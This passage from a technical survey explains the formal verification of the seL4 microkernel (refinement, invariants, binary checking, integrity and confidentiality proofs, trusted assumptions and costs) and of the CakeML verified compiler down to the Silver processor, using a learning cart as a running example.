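The executable specification began as a program in Haskell, a functional programming language. The kernel's designers could run it on a hardware simulator and test real programs on it, while a tool translated it into Isabelle/HOL for the proof team. A mistake in this translation would not invalidate the final theorem, because the proofs link the translated version to the descriptions above and below it. The designers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, which took about two person-months. They could not ship the Haskell version because it needs a runtime system much bigger than seL4, with a garbage collector that makes timing hard to predict.

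To prove anything about the C code, the team needed a formal definition of C. Their definition treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes and builds everything else, such as the layout of structures, on that. They left out features that would have complicated the proofs, so the kernel's programmers could not, for example, take the address of a local variable or call a function through a pointer.

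### Refinement and invariants

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Both are simulation proofs that treat a complete kernel operation, such as a system call, as one step.

The state machines in these proofs also include the programs that run on the kernel. Between system calls, a program can change any memory it has access to in any way, so the theorem covers every program, whether correct, buggy or malicious. The theorem about the kernel would still apply if a cart's developers retrained its neural network every night.

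Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are properties that hold in every state the kernel can reach. For instance, the scheduler can safely follow a pointer from a queue to a thread's record only if every pointer in the queues leads to a thread. The team had to show that this property holds at the start and that every kernel operation preserves it, including operations unrelated to scheduling, since a stray write anywhere could damage a queue. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on each other.

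Reusing memory shows how invariants combine. Before the kernel turns a block of memory into something new, no pointer to the block's old contents may remain anywhere. Searching all of memory would be slow. seL4 instead keeps a tree that records which capabilities came from which, and checks only that the capability for the block has no children in it. The argument that this is enough runs roughly as follows:

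1. If an object contains references to other objects, some capability to it exists.
2. Any capability to an object inside the block is a descendant of the block's own capability. If that has no children, there are no such capabilities, and so by step 1 the objects in the block contain no references.
3. References come in pairs: if x refers to y, then y has a reference that leads back to x. An object in the block has no references, so nothing refers to it.

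Steps 1 to 3 all rest on invariants, and all of those have to survive every kernel operation, including the reuse itself.

The proofs show that, under the assumptions set out below, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a system call. Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof of that code started in earnest. The proof found another 144, mostly typing errors and misreadings of the specification. In one, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but part of the code tested for zero. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement proof had already exposed those.

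seL4 was verified without becoming slow. In 2009, sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly in a related commercial kernel. The seL4 figure was for a fast route through the kernel that the proof did not yet cover. One engineer later verified this route in about five person-months by proving it equivalent to the slower general route.

### Checking the binary

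The 2009 proof ended at the C code, so everything below it, including the GCC compiler, had to be trusted. Klein and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, compiling seL4 with CompCert, and found that CompCert could translate the kernel with minor changes. But they had three reasons to look for an alternative.

One problem was that seL4 deliberately breaks the C standard. For example, it converts integers into pointers when it manages page tables. The team's definition of C permits this, but they understood that CompCert's does not, so seL4 would fail the condition in CompCert's theorem that the source program is safe. Another problem was the mismatch of logics that Heiser mentioned. Finally, CompCert does not cover the linker, which combines compiled pieces into one file. The first kernel the team built with CompCert crashed because their linker scripts relied on GCC behavior that the standard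 doesn't guarantee.

They chose translation validation instead. GCC compiles the kernel as usual, and then a set of tools tries to prove, function by function, that the binary refines the C code:

1. HOL4 reads the binary as a string of numbers. An instruction-set model from Cambridge, which its developers had tested extensively against real Arm chips, gives the numbers their meaning.
2. A decompiler by Magnus Myreen turns the instructions of each function into a mathematical function, and proves that the two have the same effect.
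3. On the other side, the tools take the Isabelle version of the same C function and adjust it so that global variables have addresses in memory, as they do in the binary.
4. The tools translate both versions into a simple common language, in which a program is a graph of basic operations.
5. Two SMT solvers, Z3 and Sonolar, try to prove that the graphs match. An SMT solver is a program that automatically searches for values satisfying a logical formula, or shows that there are none.

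Suppose a C function returns x + x for a 32-bit x. GCC might compile it to one instruction that adds register r0 to itself. The solver looks for a value of x for which the C result and the final value of r0 differ, and finds none. Loops are harder because the solver can't check an unlimited number of iterations. The tools look for points in the C loop and the compiled loop where the programs' states correspond, then prove by induction that the states correspond every time execution reaches those points.

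This method can use the invariants from the earlier proofs. Where the C code departs from the standard, the checker can't rely on the standard, but an invariant may show that a particular pointer is valid. The team's definition of C also no longer has to be correct in itself. If GCC and the definition happened to share a bug, the binary would still match, and the earlier proofs would still establish that the kernel behaves correctly.

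At GCC's optimisation level 1, the tools succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that use special hardware instructions missing from the instruction-set model. At level 2, which the kernel normally uses, they succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Of the rest, 38 contained the special instructions, one had a nested loop, and the tools failed on the other 13. Compiling at level 1 typically made system calls 15–25% slower. The checks found no compiler bugs, only small mismatches that had not caused wrong behaviour.

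The trusted base no longer contains GCC, the linker or the program that reads C into Isabelle. The validation tools, the two solvers and the instruction-set model replace them. This is a large improvement, but the link is weaker than the ones above it because no single proof assistant has checked the whole chain from specification to binary. The binary result also does not cover every verified configuration of seL4.

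### Integrity and confidentiality

Klein and colleagues proved security properties of the abstract specification itself, because a refinement proof can't show that the specification is good. They started from an access-control policy. A policy gives each group of objects a label and lists what each label may do to the others. For the cart, the label Learner might cover the inference code, the learning update and the planner, and Motor might cover the motor controller. The policy would let Learner send messages to Motor but not write to its memory.

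A state s conforms to a policy p if nobody in s has more authority than p gives them. Leaving out some side conditions, the team proved two theorems about any step the kernel takes from a state s to a state s′:

```
authority confinement:  if s conforms to p, then s′ conforms to p
integrity:              if s conforms to p, then p allows every change from s to s′
```

Because s′ also conforms to p, both theorems apply to the next step and to every step after it. The policy has to meet some conditions, such as not letting an untrusted program pass capabilities to programs with other labels.

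These theorems let a learning agent's developers show, with little work, that Learner can't alter the motor controller's memory, whatever code it runs. But Learner can still send the controller a message to drive at full speed into a wall, since the policy permits messages. The controller therefore has to check each command, and that check needs its own specification and proof.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter that flew with seL4. The computer ran critical functions such as flight planning alongside a Linux virtual machine containing untrusted software. Professional attackers with full control of that virtual machine could not break out of it or disturb the rest of the system, although they had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's test vehicles.

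Confidentiality means that a program can't obtain information it has no permission to read. This is harder to state, because the difference between s and s′ doesn't show what information a program has obtained. The theorem therefore compares two runs. In simplified form, if two states look the same to program P but may differ in another program's private memory, they still look the same to P after the kernel takes a step in each.

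Refinement does not automatically preserve properties that compare runs. Suppose P can read a variable that the specification lets the kernel set to either 0 or 1. A kernel that sets it to match a secret bit refines this specification, because each run does something permitted, but P can now read the secret. Open choices make an abstract specification convenient but can compromise confidentiality, so the team had to write a second version without any open choices that a program could notice, and repair the refinement proof for it. They also changed the scheduler to rotate between groups of programs on a fixed timetable, so that its decisions would not reveal what any group was doing.

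Proving integrity and authority confinement took 7.4 person-months, and proving confidentiality took 40.7, including 18.5 for the second specification and the repairs. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

The theorems help only if the system starts in a state that conforms to its policy. Developers can describe the initial capabilities in a language called capDL, and a program sets them up when the system boots. By 2014 the team had proved the design of that program correct, but not its C code.

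A proof about a planner running on seL4 would also need facts about kernel calls, such as "when this call returns, the message has arrived and the rest of my memory is unchanged". The reference manual describes calls in this way, but Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved that the abstract specification meets those descriptions. Calls that wait for another program are the hardest cases, because the kernel may handle any number of unrelated events before such a call returns, and the proof has to cover them all. Sison's group has nearly finished proofs for a few calls.

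### What the proofs assume

The next table compares the assumptions of 2009 with what has happened to them since:

| Assumption | In 2009 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, linker and definition of C | Trusted | Removed where the binary check applies |
| Handwritten assembly, including code that saves and restores registers | Trusted | Still trusted |
| Boot code (1,200 lines of C) | Trusted | Still trusted |
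| Correct handling of caches, including the one for address translation | Trusted | Still trusted |
| Hardware | Trusted | Still trusted |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Not in the model | The security proofs assume that this is switched off |
| Timing | Not in the model | A separate analysis bounds how long calls take; proofs about timing leaks are unfinished |

Cameras often deliver images by direct memory access, so it matters for a cart with a camera. A faulty or misconfigured device could use it to overwrite any program's memory, and the integrity theorem would not apply. Some processors have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, and Heiser's group is working on a clean model of it for seL4, according to the summit abstracts published by seL4 (2026). In the same collection, Daniel Schwyn proposes moving most of the boot code's decisions out of the kernel,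 which would make the kernel's starting state easier to specify.

Timing raises two problems. The first is whether the kernel responds soon enough. By 2014 the team had used a detailed processor model, outside the proof assistants, to compute upper limits on how long every system call could take. Heiser's group is now redoing this analysis for a newer version of the kernel on 64-bit RISC-V. The second is that programs can leak secrets through timing. If one program fills a cache, the next program runs more slowly, and the two can use this to communicate. Sison explains that an operating system can prevent such leaks only if the hardware can clear or divide up all such shared state. The x86 and Arm processors that his group's colleagues tested lacked some of the necessary instructions. A RISC-V research platform called Cheshire now has them, and the proof for seL4 will assume hardware that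 has them.

The record so far supports both the proofs and the concern about their assumptions. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009. In that time it has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code, and in the proofs' assumptions about compilers and hardware. CompCert's bugs were also outside its verified code.

### What it cost

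Klein and colleagues published this breakdown in 2014. They counted the effort for the security proofs week by week and estimated most of the rest:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell version | 2.2 |
| General tools and libraries for the proofs | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification, with invariants | 8 |
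| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Checking the binary | 2 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |

The first five rows cover the project as it stood in 2009 and total 22.7 person-years. The proof then had 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for every line of C. CompCert needed about five lines of proof for each line of compiler code. A kernel needs more proof per line because its parts share so much data, and an invariant about any of that data has to hold throughout.

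Other sources give totals of about 25 person-years, but they count different work. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* includes the design, documentation and writing of the kernel. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* counts the verification, including exploratory work and models that the team never used. It attributes about 12 of these person-years to the kernel's own proof, compared with 11 in the table. The half person-year for the specifications may explain the difference, since adding it to the table's figure gives 11.5.

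The published costs per line of code are also easy to misread because they cover different amounts of work. Klein and colleagues' figure of $362 covers all 22.7 person-years, while Klein's figure of less than $350 covers only 12. For 8,700 lines of C, the first implies that a person-year costs about $139,000, and the second up to $254,000. Klein's figure for all 25 person-years is $700 per line. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper that a vendor wrote with members of the seL4 team, presents the $362 as the cost of the correctness proof alone, though that figure includes writing the kernel. The paper adds $78 per line for the security proofs.

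People usually compare the proof's cost with that of certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. As a rule of thumb, certification at the scheme's second-highest level costs $1,000 per line of code. The 2009 paper printed this as $10,000, which Klein and colleagues later called an embarrassing typo, so any claim that the proof was 20 or 30 times cheaper than certification probably comes from that error. The estimates for repeating the work on a similar kernel are $127, about $200 and about $230 per line. All come from people involved in the project and assume a team that already has the tools and experience.

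### How effort grows with size

Klein and colleagues also studied whether the effort a proof takes can be predicted. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* summarises three studies of the seL4 proofs that they carried out with Mark Staples and others. The length of a system call's specification was roughly proportional to the length of its C code, and the effort a proof took was roughly proportional to the proof's length. But the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of its statement, measured as the number of distinct definitions the statement depends on.

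Together these results suggest that doubling the size of a specification roughly quadruples the proof effort. If so, splitting a system into two independent halves would halve the total effort, since each half would need a quarter of the original effort. That would favour an agent with a small, separate checker for motor commands over one whose proof has to cover the planner and controller together.

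The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The third study measured individual lemmas, not whole specifications, and the rate of growth varied widely between projects. In most cases, the relation was also much weaker until the researchers discounted definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Other researchers looked for the relation in about 200 entries of a public archive of Isabelle proofs and found that it held well in only about 50, though software verification was strongly represented among those. No formula of this kind can allow for mathematical difficulty either, since a theorem with a very short statement, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, can need a very long proof.

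### The cost of change

Developers change working software all the time, and each change to seL4 can break proofs. The cost depends less on how much code changes than on how many invariants the change affects. Klein and colleagues give several examples:

- Small local optimisations took about a day to write and two or three days to verify.
- A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write, and less than a week to verify.
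- Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to design and write, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- Reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message once, changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify. The kernel creates and deletes them during message passing, and earlier invariants had relied on tight restrictions on when this could happen.

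The largest change so far is the mixed-criticality version of seL4. It allocates processor time separately to critical and less important programs on the same processor, so that a slow image-recognition program, for example, could not delay a cart's brakes. The designers had added real-time scheduling for such systems by 2017. Proofcraft (2026), a company that members of the original team founded to continue the proofs, announced on 29 June 2026 that it had proved this version functionally correct, but only on RISC-V. For about nine years, developers who needed guaranteed processor time had to use a version without this proof. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

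Moving existing proofs to new processors takes time as well. The original proofs were for 32-bit Arm. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft completed functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality on 21 August 2026. In the summit abstracts, Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains one new difficulty, which is that floating-point registers can keep their contents after the kernel has switched to another program. If the proof ignored these registers, a neural network's data could leak through them. Proofcraft also relaxed the fixed timetable that confidentiality requires. Since June 2026 a system can switch between several timetables while it runs, for example one for starting up and one for normal operation.

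The verified versions of seL4 still use a single core. In another version, one kernel manages several cores, but it has no complete proof, and the seL4 project has found defects in it. In April 2026 Proofcraft presented progress on proofs for a different arrangement, with a separate copy of the kernel on each core. This avoids most of the difficulty of verifying concurrent code, because each copy can work much as the single-core kernel does today. Programs running on top of these kernels would still run in parallel, as inference code usually needs to, and their developers would have to supply any proof about how the programs share data.

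At this pace, the number of people who can write such proofs limits how quickly a verified kernel can change. "Whole systems proved at the binary level with AI agents" covers attempts to write them with language models, including proofs about xv6, a small teaching operating system, and tests on seL4's lemmas.

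## CakeML: from functions in logic to machine code and a processor

CompCert's proofs end at abstract assembly code, and seL4's binary check depends on several tools outside Isabelle. CakeML's proof chain runs from functions in logic to the bytes of a program within one proof assistant, HOL4. In 2019 its developers extended the chain to the design of a processor. The programming language in the middle of the chain, also called CakeML, is a large subset of Standard ML. Like other functional languages, it treats functions as values and relies on a garbage collector.

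Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens started the CakeML project around 2012 in reaction to how people turned functions in a proof assistant into running programs. The usual routine, as Myreen describes it in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (2021), was to define functions in logic, prove theorems about them, and have a tool generate matching code in ML or Haskell. No theorem connected the code to the functions. CompCert has the same gap, because it relies on Rocq's extraction tool. *Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from Higher-Order Logic* (Myreen and Owens, 2012) points out that the functions and the code look alike but are defined very differently. A function in logic is a mathematical object, while an ML function is defined by the steps a machine takes to execute it. Ramana Kumar and Michael Norrish joined the project, and in 2014 Kumar, Myreen and colleagues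 published *CakeML*, which presents a compiler proved correct down to x86 machine code.

### From a definition to source code

Lööw and colleagues use a program that counts words to illustrate the whole chain. Its core is one line of logic:

```
count(text) = length(tokens(is_space, text))
```

`tokens` splits the text at spaces, so the count for "stop at the line" is 4. The specification, `wc_spec(input, output)`, relates each input text to the output a correct program prints for it.

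The CakeML translator turns functions like `count` into source code. It works through a definition from the inside out. For each part, it generates code and a theorem that the code evaluates to that part's value, combining these theorems as it goes. The final theorem, called the certificate theorem, relates the whole program to the whole function. Nobody has to trust the translator, because HOL4's proof checker checks every step of every certificate. A bug in the translator can make a translation fail, but it can't produce a certificate for a wrong program.

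Functions in logic can't read a file or print anything, so the word counter also needs a short piece of CakeML code that reads the text, calls `count` and prints the result. Programmers can write such code by hand and verify it in a separation logic for CakeML, similar to what VST provides for C. Let `source(p, w)` be the set of behaviours of program p when w describes the outside world, including the input text. The theorem about the source program is then that, for some list of input and output events io,

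```
source(wc, w) = {terminates successfully with io}
and wc_spec(input, printed(io))
```

### Through the compiler

Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend*, describe the second version of the compiler, which the team had rewritten almost completely to produce faster code. It used 12 intermediate languages, and the current version uses eight. These are the main stages:

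| Language | What a program looks like at this stage |
|---|---|
| CakeML | Source code with modules, pattern matching and functions as values |
| ClosLang | Modules and pattern matching are gone; functions can take several arguments at once |
| BVL | A function value is now a block of data that contains a pointer to code |
| DataLang | Every operation assigns its result to a local variable |
| WordLang | Every value fits in a machine word or lies in a finite memory |
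| StackLang | The stack is an array, and the garbage collector is ordinary code |
| LabLang | Assembly code with labels for jumps |
| Machine code | A list of bytes |

The word counter's code is too long to print at each stage, but Gomez-Londoño and Myreen (2021), in *A flat reachability-based measure for CakeML's cost semantics*, give a smaller example. Their function puts the list [1,2,3] in front of its argument. In DataLang it looks roughly like this, where v0 is the argument and `::` adds an element to the front of a list:

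```
reserve 9 words of memory
v1 = []
v2 = 3
v3 = v2 :: v1
v4 = 2
v5 = v4 :: v3
v6 = 1
v7 = v6 :: v5
v8 = v7 ++ v0
return v8
```

Each `::` needs three words: one for a header, one for the element and one for the rest of the list. The compiler has merged the three requests for memory into one.

DataLang's numbers, like those of the logic and CakeML, have no upper limit, but the step to WordLang has to represent them in words of 32 or 64 bits. It gives small numbers a last bit of 0 and pointers a last bit of 1. If the word for a small number n is 2n, then 3 becomes 6, and adding 6 to itself gives 12, which stands for 6, so an ordinary add instruction works. A single test afterwards catches sums that are too big and inputs that were really pointers to large numbers. In those cases, a verified library routine does the addition. When the doubling program from the first section doubles 3,000,000,000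 on a 32-bit machine, the result is 6,000,000,000, as in ordinary arithmetic. This avoids the mismatch between the two teams' plus signs, but numbers can now use up memory.

The garbage collector complicated the proof for register allocation. It copies everything reachable from the stack into a new area of memory, and the order of the values on the stack, which the register allocator determines, affects where each piece of data ends up. Tan and colleagues added an arbitrary sequence of reorderings to the definition of WordLang and proved the step from DataLang correct for every such sequence. In the allocator's proof, they could then choose the sequence that matched the allocator's decisions. They also proved that the graph-colouring algorithm always gives a valid result so, unlike CompCert, the compiler doesn't need to check the output of an unverified allocator.

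As in CompCert, most of the simulation proofs go in the direction of compilation. The team defined each language by an interpreter with a clock so that the proofs could handle programs that run forever. Every function call uses one tick, and the interpreter times out when none are left. A program runs forever if the interpreter times out no matter how many ticks it starts with. One proof for each pass therefore covers both programs that stop and programs that don't. Optimisations that remove calls would change the tick count, so they leave behind instructions that only use a tick. The compiler deletes these instructions near the end of compilation.

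### The compiler theorem

Let `machine(m, w)` be the set of behaviours of the processor when it starts in state m. In slightly simplified form, the theorem is

```
if    compile(p) = code
and   source(p, w) does not include Fail
and   installed(code, w, m)
then  machine(m, w) ⊆ source(p, w) ∪ cut_short(source(p, w))
```

The set `cut_short(S)` contains every run that has the same input and output as some run in S up to some point and then stops with an out-of-memory error. If the code is correctly installed, it behaves exactly as the source program does, either throughout or until it runs out of memory and stops.

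`Fail` stands for errors such as adding a number to a list. The compiler's type inference rejects every program that could make such an error, and the team proved that the remaining programs never fail. CakeML's users therefore don't have to prove safety themselves, as CompCert's users do. The compiled code checks every array index, so writing past the end of an array raises an exception that the program can handle, and this does not count as failing. These checks take time. Myreen reports that CakeML's code runs at speeds in the same range as code from several established ML compilers, but Tan and colleagues found that it performed worse on programs that use arrays heavily. Matrix computations would probably have the same problem.

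Much like CompCert's theorem, this one could be satisfied by a useless compiler. It would hold even if every compiled program immediately ran out of memory. Tan and colleagues reply that a few simple experiments are enough to rule this out.

To apply the theorem to the word counter, Lööw and colleagues ran the compiler inside HOL4. The compiler is a function in logic, so HOL4 can work out its result by repeatedly replacing terms with their definitions. This produces a theorem of the form `compile(wc) = wc_bytes`, where `wc_bytes` is a specific list of numbers. Combined with the theorem about the source program, it gives

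```
if    installed(wc_bytes, w, m)
then  for some io:
        machine(m, w) ⊆ S ∪ cut_short(S),  where S = {terminates successfully with io}
        and wc_spec(input, printed(io))
```

To find out what the bytes do, a reader needs to read only `wc_spec`, `machine`, `installed` and the definition of running out of memory, because neither the compiler nor the source language appears in the final theorem. The same was true of the three-instruction doubling program.

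### Compiling the compiler

Inside HOL4 the compiler runs very slowly, so users also need a version that runs directly on a processor. CompCert's developers get theirs through extraction, whereas CakeML's developers treat their compiler like any other function:

1. The translator turns `compile` into a CakeML program, with a certificate that the program computes the same function.
2. HOL4 evaluates `compile` on this program. The result is a list of bytes and a theorem that the compiler produces them.
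3. The compiler theorem then implies that the bytes behave like `compile`, apart from running out of memory.

This is bootstrapping inside the logic. Kumar and colleagues did it first, although they had to separately verify the last part of the compiler, from an intermediate bytecode to x86. By 2019 the process covered the whole compiler. Translation took about 9 hours and evaluation another 24 to 30. To keep evaluation that short, the team evaluated many functions in parallel and used a faster program outside HOL4 to compute the register allocation. HOL4 only had to check the allocation, so the final theorem has no extra assumptions.

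The bootstrapped compiler takes two or three seconds to compile a one-line program on an Intel processor, but it outputs a file instead of a theorem. Tan and colleagues could have applied the compiler theorem a second time to cover the compiled programs, but had not done so because they had no formal model of how an operating system links and loads a program. A developer who wants a theorem about one particular program, such as a cart's motor controller, would therefore compile it inside HOL4.

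Bootstrapping removes the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler from the trusted base. Monniaux and Boulmé's review of CompCert's bugs suggests that this may be a modest gain. CakeML's theorem also covers the step from abstract assembly to machine code, where most of those bugs were, because it includes a proof that each instruction is correctly encoded as bytes.

### Ruling out the early stop

For some programs, such as a cart's planner, stopping early can be as bad as a wrong answer. When Tan and colleagues reduced the heap (the memory for a program's data) from the compiler's default of 1,000 MB to 10 MB in their tests, three of 16 benchmark programs ran out of memory, which the theorem allows.

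The project later added a way to prove that a given program stays within a given amount of memory. It extends the definition of DataLang with limits for the heap and the stack, and with a flag that starts as true. At each operation that needs memory, the flag becomes false if the limit might not be enough. For the small function above, the first check is

```
size(data still in use) + 9 ≤ heap limit
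```

If someone proves that the flag stays true throughout a program's run, another theorem implies that the machine code never stops early for lack of memory. A guarantee that the source program eventually does something useful then also holds for the machine code.

Calculating `size` is hard because data can be shared. Two variables may refer to the same list, which should count only once. The original definition walked through the data and remembered what it had already counted, so the result for one value depended on which others came before it. This made it hard to prove even that the order of the values doesn't affect the total. Gomez-Londoño and Myreen replaced this with a definition that first finds the set of all addresses the program can still reach, then adds up the sizes of the data there. Their first experiments suggest that this makes the proofs shorter.

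Each program still needs its own proof. For a planner that searches through possible routes, the proof would have to bound how much the search stores at any one time. The theorem also does not cover timing, so a garbage collection could delay an urgent command. CakeML's *Projects* page lists the work on memory bounds as idle.

### Down to the processor

On an x86 or Arm chip, the theorem about the word counter assumes that the chip follows an instruction-set model, and nobody has proved that it does. Lööw and colleagues removed this assumption by designing their own processor, Silver, and proving that it follows its instruction-set model. Silver is a simple 32-bit processor that executes one instruction at a time.

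They wrote the design as a HOL4 function that computes the circuit's next state at each clock cycle. Another proof-producing translator, similar to the one for CakeML, turned it into Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware. The theorem about the processor is

```
for every k there is an m such that
   the Verilog circuit after m clock cycles
   matches the instruction-set model after k instructions
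```

Here m is larger than k because an instruction takes several cycles, some of which the processor spends waiting for memory. This theorem doesn't restrict what happens between instructions, so to show that the word counter's output stays the same after the program finishes, the team needed a separate proof that nothing visible changes at any later clock cycle.

The predicate `installed` also contained assumptions about system calls, such as that a call to read input returns the right text. Silver has no operating system, so Lööw and colleagues wrote the necessary calls in Silver machine code and verified them by hand. They describe this set-up work as much more laborious than expected. They then had to assume only that the right code and data are in memory at the start, that the memory and other devices around the processor behave as modelled, and that the input is no longer than about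 5 MB. Their final theorem is that, under these assumptions, the circuit eventually halts and stays halted, having printed the correct word count if the program reports success and an initial part of the correct output otherwise.

Running real programs exposed a weakness in the compiler theorem's out-of-memory clause. The compiled code began by checking the memory layout, and if a check failed, the program stopped and reported that it was out of memory. The first programs on Silver stopped unexpectedly because the layout and startup code were slightly wrong. The clause was meant for programs that run out of memory, but it also allowed these stops, so the proof checker did not flag the errors. The team has since changed the checks so that they no longer stop the program.

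Silver ran on an FPGA, a chip that users can configure as a circuit of their choice. The team used it to run the word counter, a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler itself. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines took a few seconds. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours, roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times as long as on the Intel processor. Running the compiler was still an advance, because CLI's stack in the 1980s could not run its own compilers, but Silver was too slow to process a cart's camera images.

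In the 2000s, the Verisoft project had already built a stack around a much more sophisticated processor, VAMP, which could work on several instructions at once and execute them out of order. But an unverified tool produced VAMP's Verilog code, and the project had no verified machine-code version of its compiler.

Below Silver's theorem, one has to trust the formal model of Verilog, the program that prints the Verilog code, the commercial tool that turns it into an FPGA configuration, and the FPGA and memory chips. Some extra Verilog connects the processor to its surroundings, and a Python script on a neighbouring Arm processor running Linux loads the memory and handles the output. Lööw and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience and say that some of these dependencies could be reduced with little effort. Lööw later verified a compiler from a subset of Verilog to netlists, which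 describe a circuit as connected hardware components. This could extend the chain of proofs down to netlists, but CakeML's developers list the hardware work as idle.

### What has to be trusted

The next table compares the assumptions for an ordinary processor with those for Silver:

| Assumption | x86, Arm, MIPS or RISC-V | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction-set model is right | Trusted | Proved for the Verilog design |
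| The machine starts in the right state | The linker, the operating system and a short piece of unverified assembly must place code and data correctly and set some registers | The memory must have the right contents; verified code sets the registers |
| Foreign functions behave as modelled | Trusted | Proved for the command line and the standard input and output |
| Other software leaves the program's memory alone | Trusted | No other software runs on the processor |
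| HOL4's proof checker is right | Trusted | Trusted |

The instruction-set models need to be right only for the instructions the compiler generates, a small part of x86. Kumar and colleagues based their model on an earlier model of 32-bit x86 that its developers had tested against real chips. They put HOL4's proof checker at about 1,000 lines.

A foreign function is any code outside CakeML that a program calls. For a cart, the functions that fetch a camera image or set a motor's speed would be foreign functions, and someone would have to write a model of each. CakeML's definition of reading a file shows how detailed these models are, specifying which bytes of a shared array hold the length of the result, where the text goes and what happens on failure. Myreen mentions projects that run filters and monitors written in CakeML on seL4. The integrity proofs for seL4 address the assumption about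 other software's access to memory, but they are written in Isabelle, so combining them with CakeML's theorem would require proving that the two use the same definitions.

Tan and colleagues' proofs about the garbage collector cover only single-threaded programs, so CakeML, like CompCert, has no theorem for multithreaded inference code.

### What it cost

CakeML's developers do not seem to have published an estimate of their effort in person-years. The first version had four authors and appeared about two years after the project began. For several years the project had no funding of its own and no official leader, and people joined because they were interested. The CakeML website now credits more than 50 people. Several bachelor's and master's students have contributed to the compiler, for example by writing and verifying a new optimisation.

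In 2019 CakeML contained about 100,000 lines of HOL4 proof scripts. AbsInt reports the same size for CompCert, along with six person-years of work. CakeML may have taken a similar amount of work, but this is a very rough guess, since lines in different proof assistants are hard to compare. The guess also leaves out much of the first compiler, which the team replaced.

### Other languages on the same lower links

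A new language can reuse CakeML's register allocator, garbage collector and proofs about machine code if its compiler produces one of CakeML's languages. Its developers have to verify only the steps down to that language, because the existing theorems cover the rest. Several projects do this, including PureCake, Pancake and a compiler for Dafny.

PureCake is a compiler for a language like Haskell, which delays each computation until the program needs its result. Kanabar (2023), one of its developers, wrote in his thesis that CompCert and CakeML were the only general-purpose compilers with end-to-end proofs before it. PureCake generates CakeML source code, so it reuses the entire CakeML compiler. However, delayed computations behave differently from ordinary CakeML data, so the developers are adding optimisations for them to the garbage collector.

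Pancake is a simple language for device drivers, with a small memory footprint that the programmer controls. It reuses only the lower part of the CakeML compiler. In seL4, drivers are ordinary programs that the kernel's proof doesn't cover, so Pancake could help to verify the drivers that connect a verified kernel to a cart's camera or motors.

Dafny is a language in which programmers write specifications next to their code. Amazon Web Services has used it to rebuild its authorisation engine. Dafny's verifier computes logical conditions that together imply the program meets its specification, and passes them to an SMT solver. Its compiler translates the program into a language such as C#. Neither the verifier nor the compiler has a correctness proof, and researchers have found bugs in both that could undermine Dafny's guarantees.

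In December 2025 Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan published *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, which replaces both tools for part of the language. They defined a subset of Dafny in HOL4, including loops, arrays and methods that can call each other, and verified a compiler from it to CakeML. The proof had to handle differences between the two languages. For instance, CakeML has no `while` loops and no way to return early from a function, so the compiler turns each loop into a function that calls itself and each early return into an exception. Nezamabadi and colleagues compiled and ran 18 small programs, including a binary search.

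They also verified a program that generates the logical conditions. For two examples, one of which swaps two elements of an array, they proved the conditions in HOL4 and obtained theorems about the compiled CakeML functions. These theorems do not depend on an SMT solver, but someone has to prove the conditions that the solver would normally handle automatically.

The top of this chain is less secure than the rest. An unverified program, based on Dafny's existing front end, reads the source text and passes it to HOL4. *Misquoted No More* (2026) points out that nothing formally connects the definition of Dafny in such work to the actual language. The two already differ on new arrays, which contain arbitrary values in Dafny but default values such as zero in the HOL4 definition. A proof that relied on those defaults would be valid in HOL4 but not for Dafny as its manual describes it.

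All three projects work in HOL4, which lets them use CakeML's theorems directly. Lars Hupel and Tobias Nipkow built a similar front end in Isabelle. It shares most of CakeML's definition with the HOL4 side through Lem, a tool that exports definitions to both proof assistants. Any language that compiles through CakeML also inherits its out-of-memory clause, unless someone proves a memory bound. CakeML also supports applications closer to an agent's needs, including Candle, a verified proof assistant ("Verified proof checkers and agents that act on proofs"), and the code beneath a verified planner ("Planning and learning algorithms with proofs that reach running code").

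## Verified proof checkers and agents that act on proofs

CompCert, seL4 and CakeML all depend on the proof checker of some proof assistant. For this reason, Kumar (2016) argues in *Self-compilation and self-verification* that effort spent on verifying a theorem prover "multiplies outwards". A learning agent would also need a proof checker if it were allowed to change its own program only after proving the change safe. Kumar, one of CakeML's original developers, worked on both problems, and the same theorem of logic limits what anyone can prove in either case.

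### A logic described in itself

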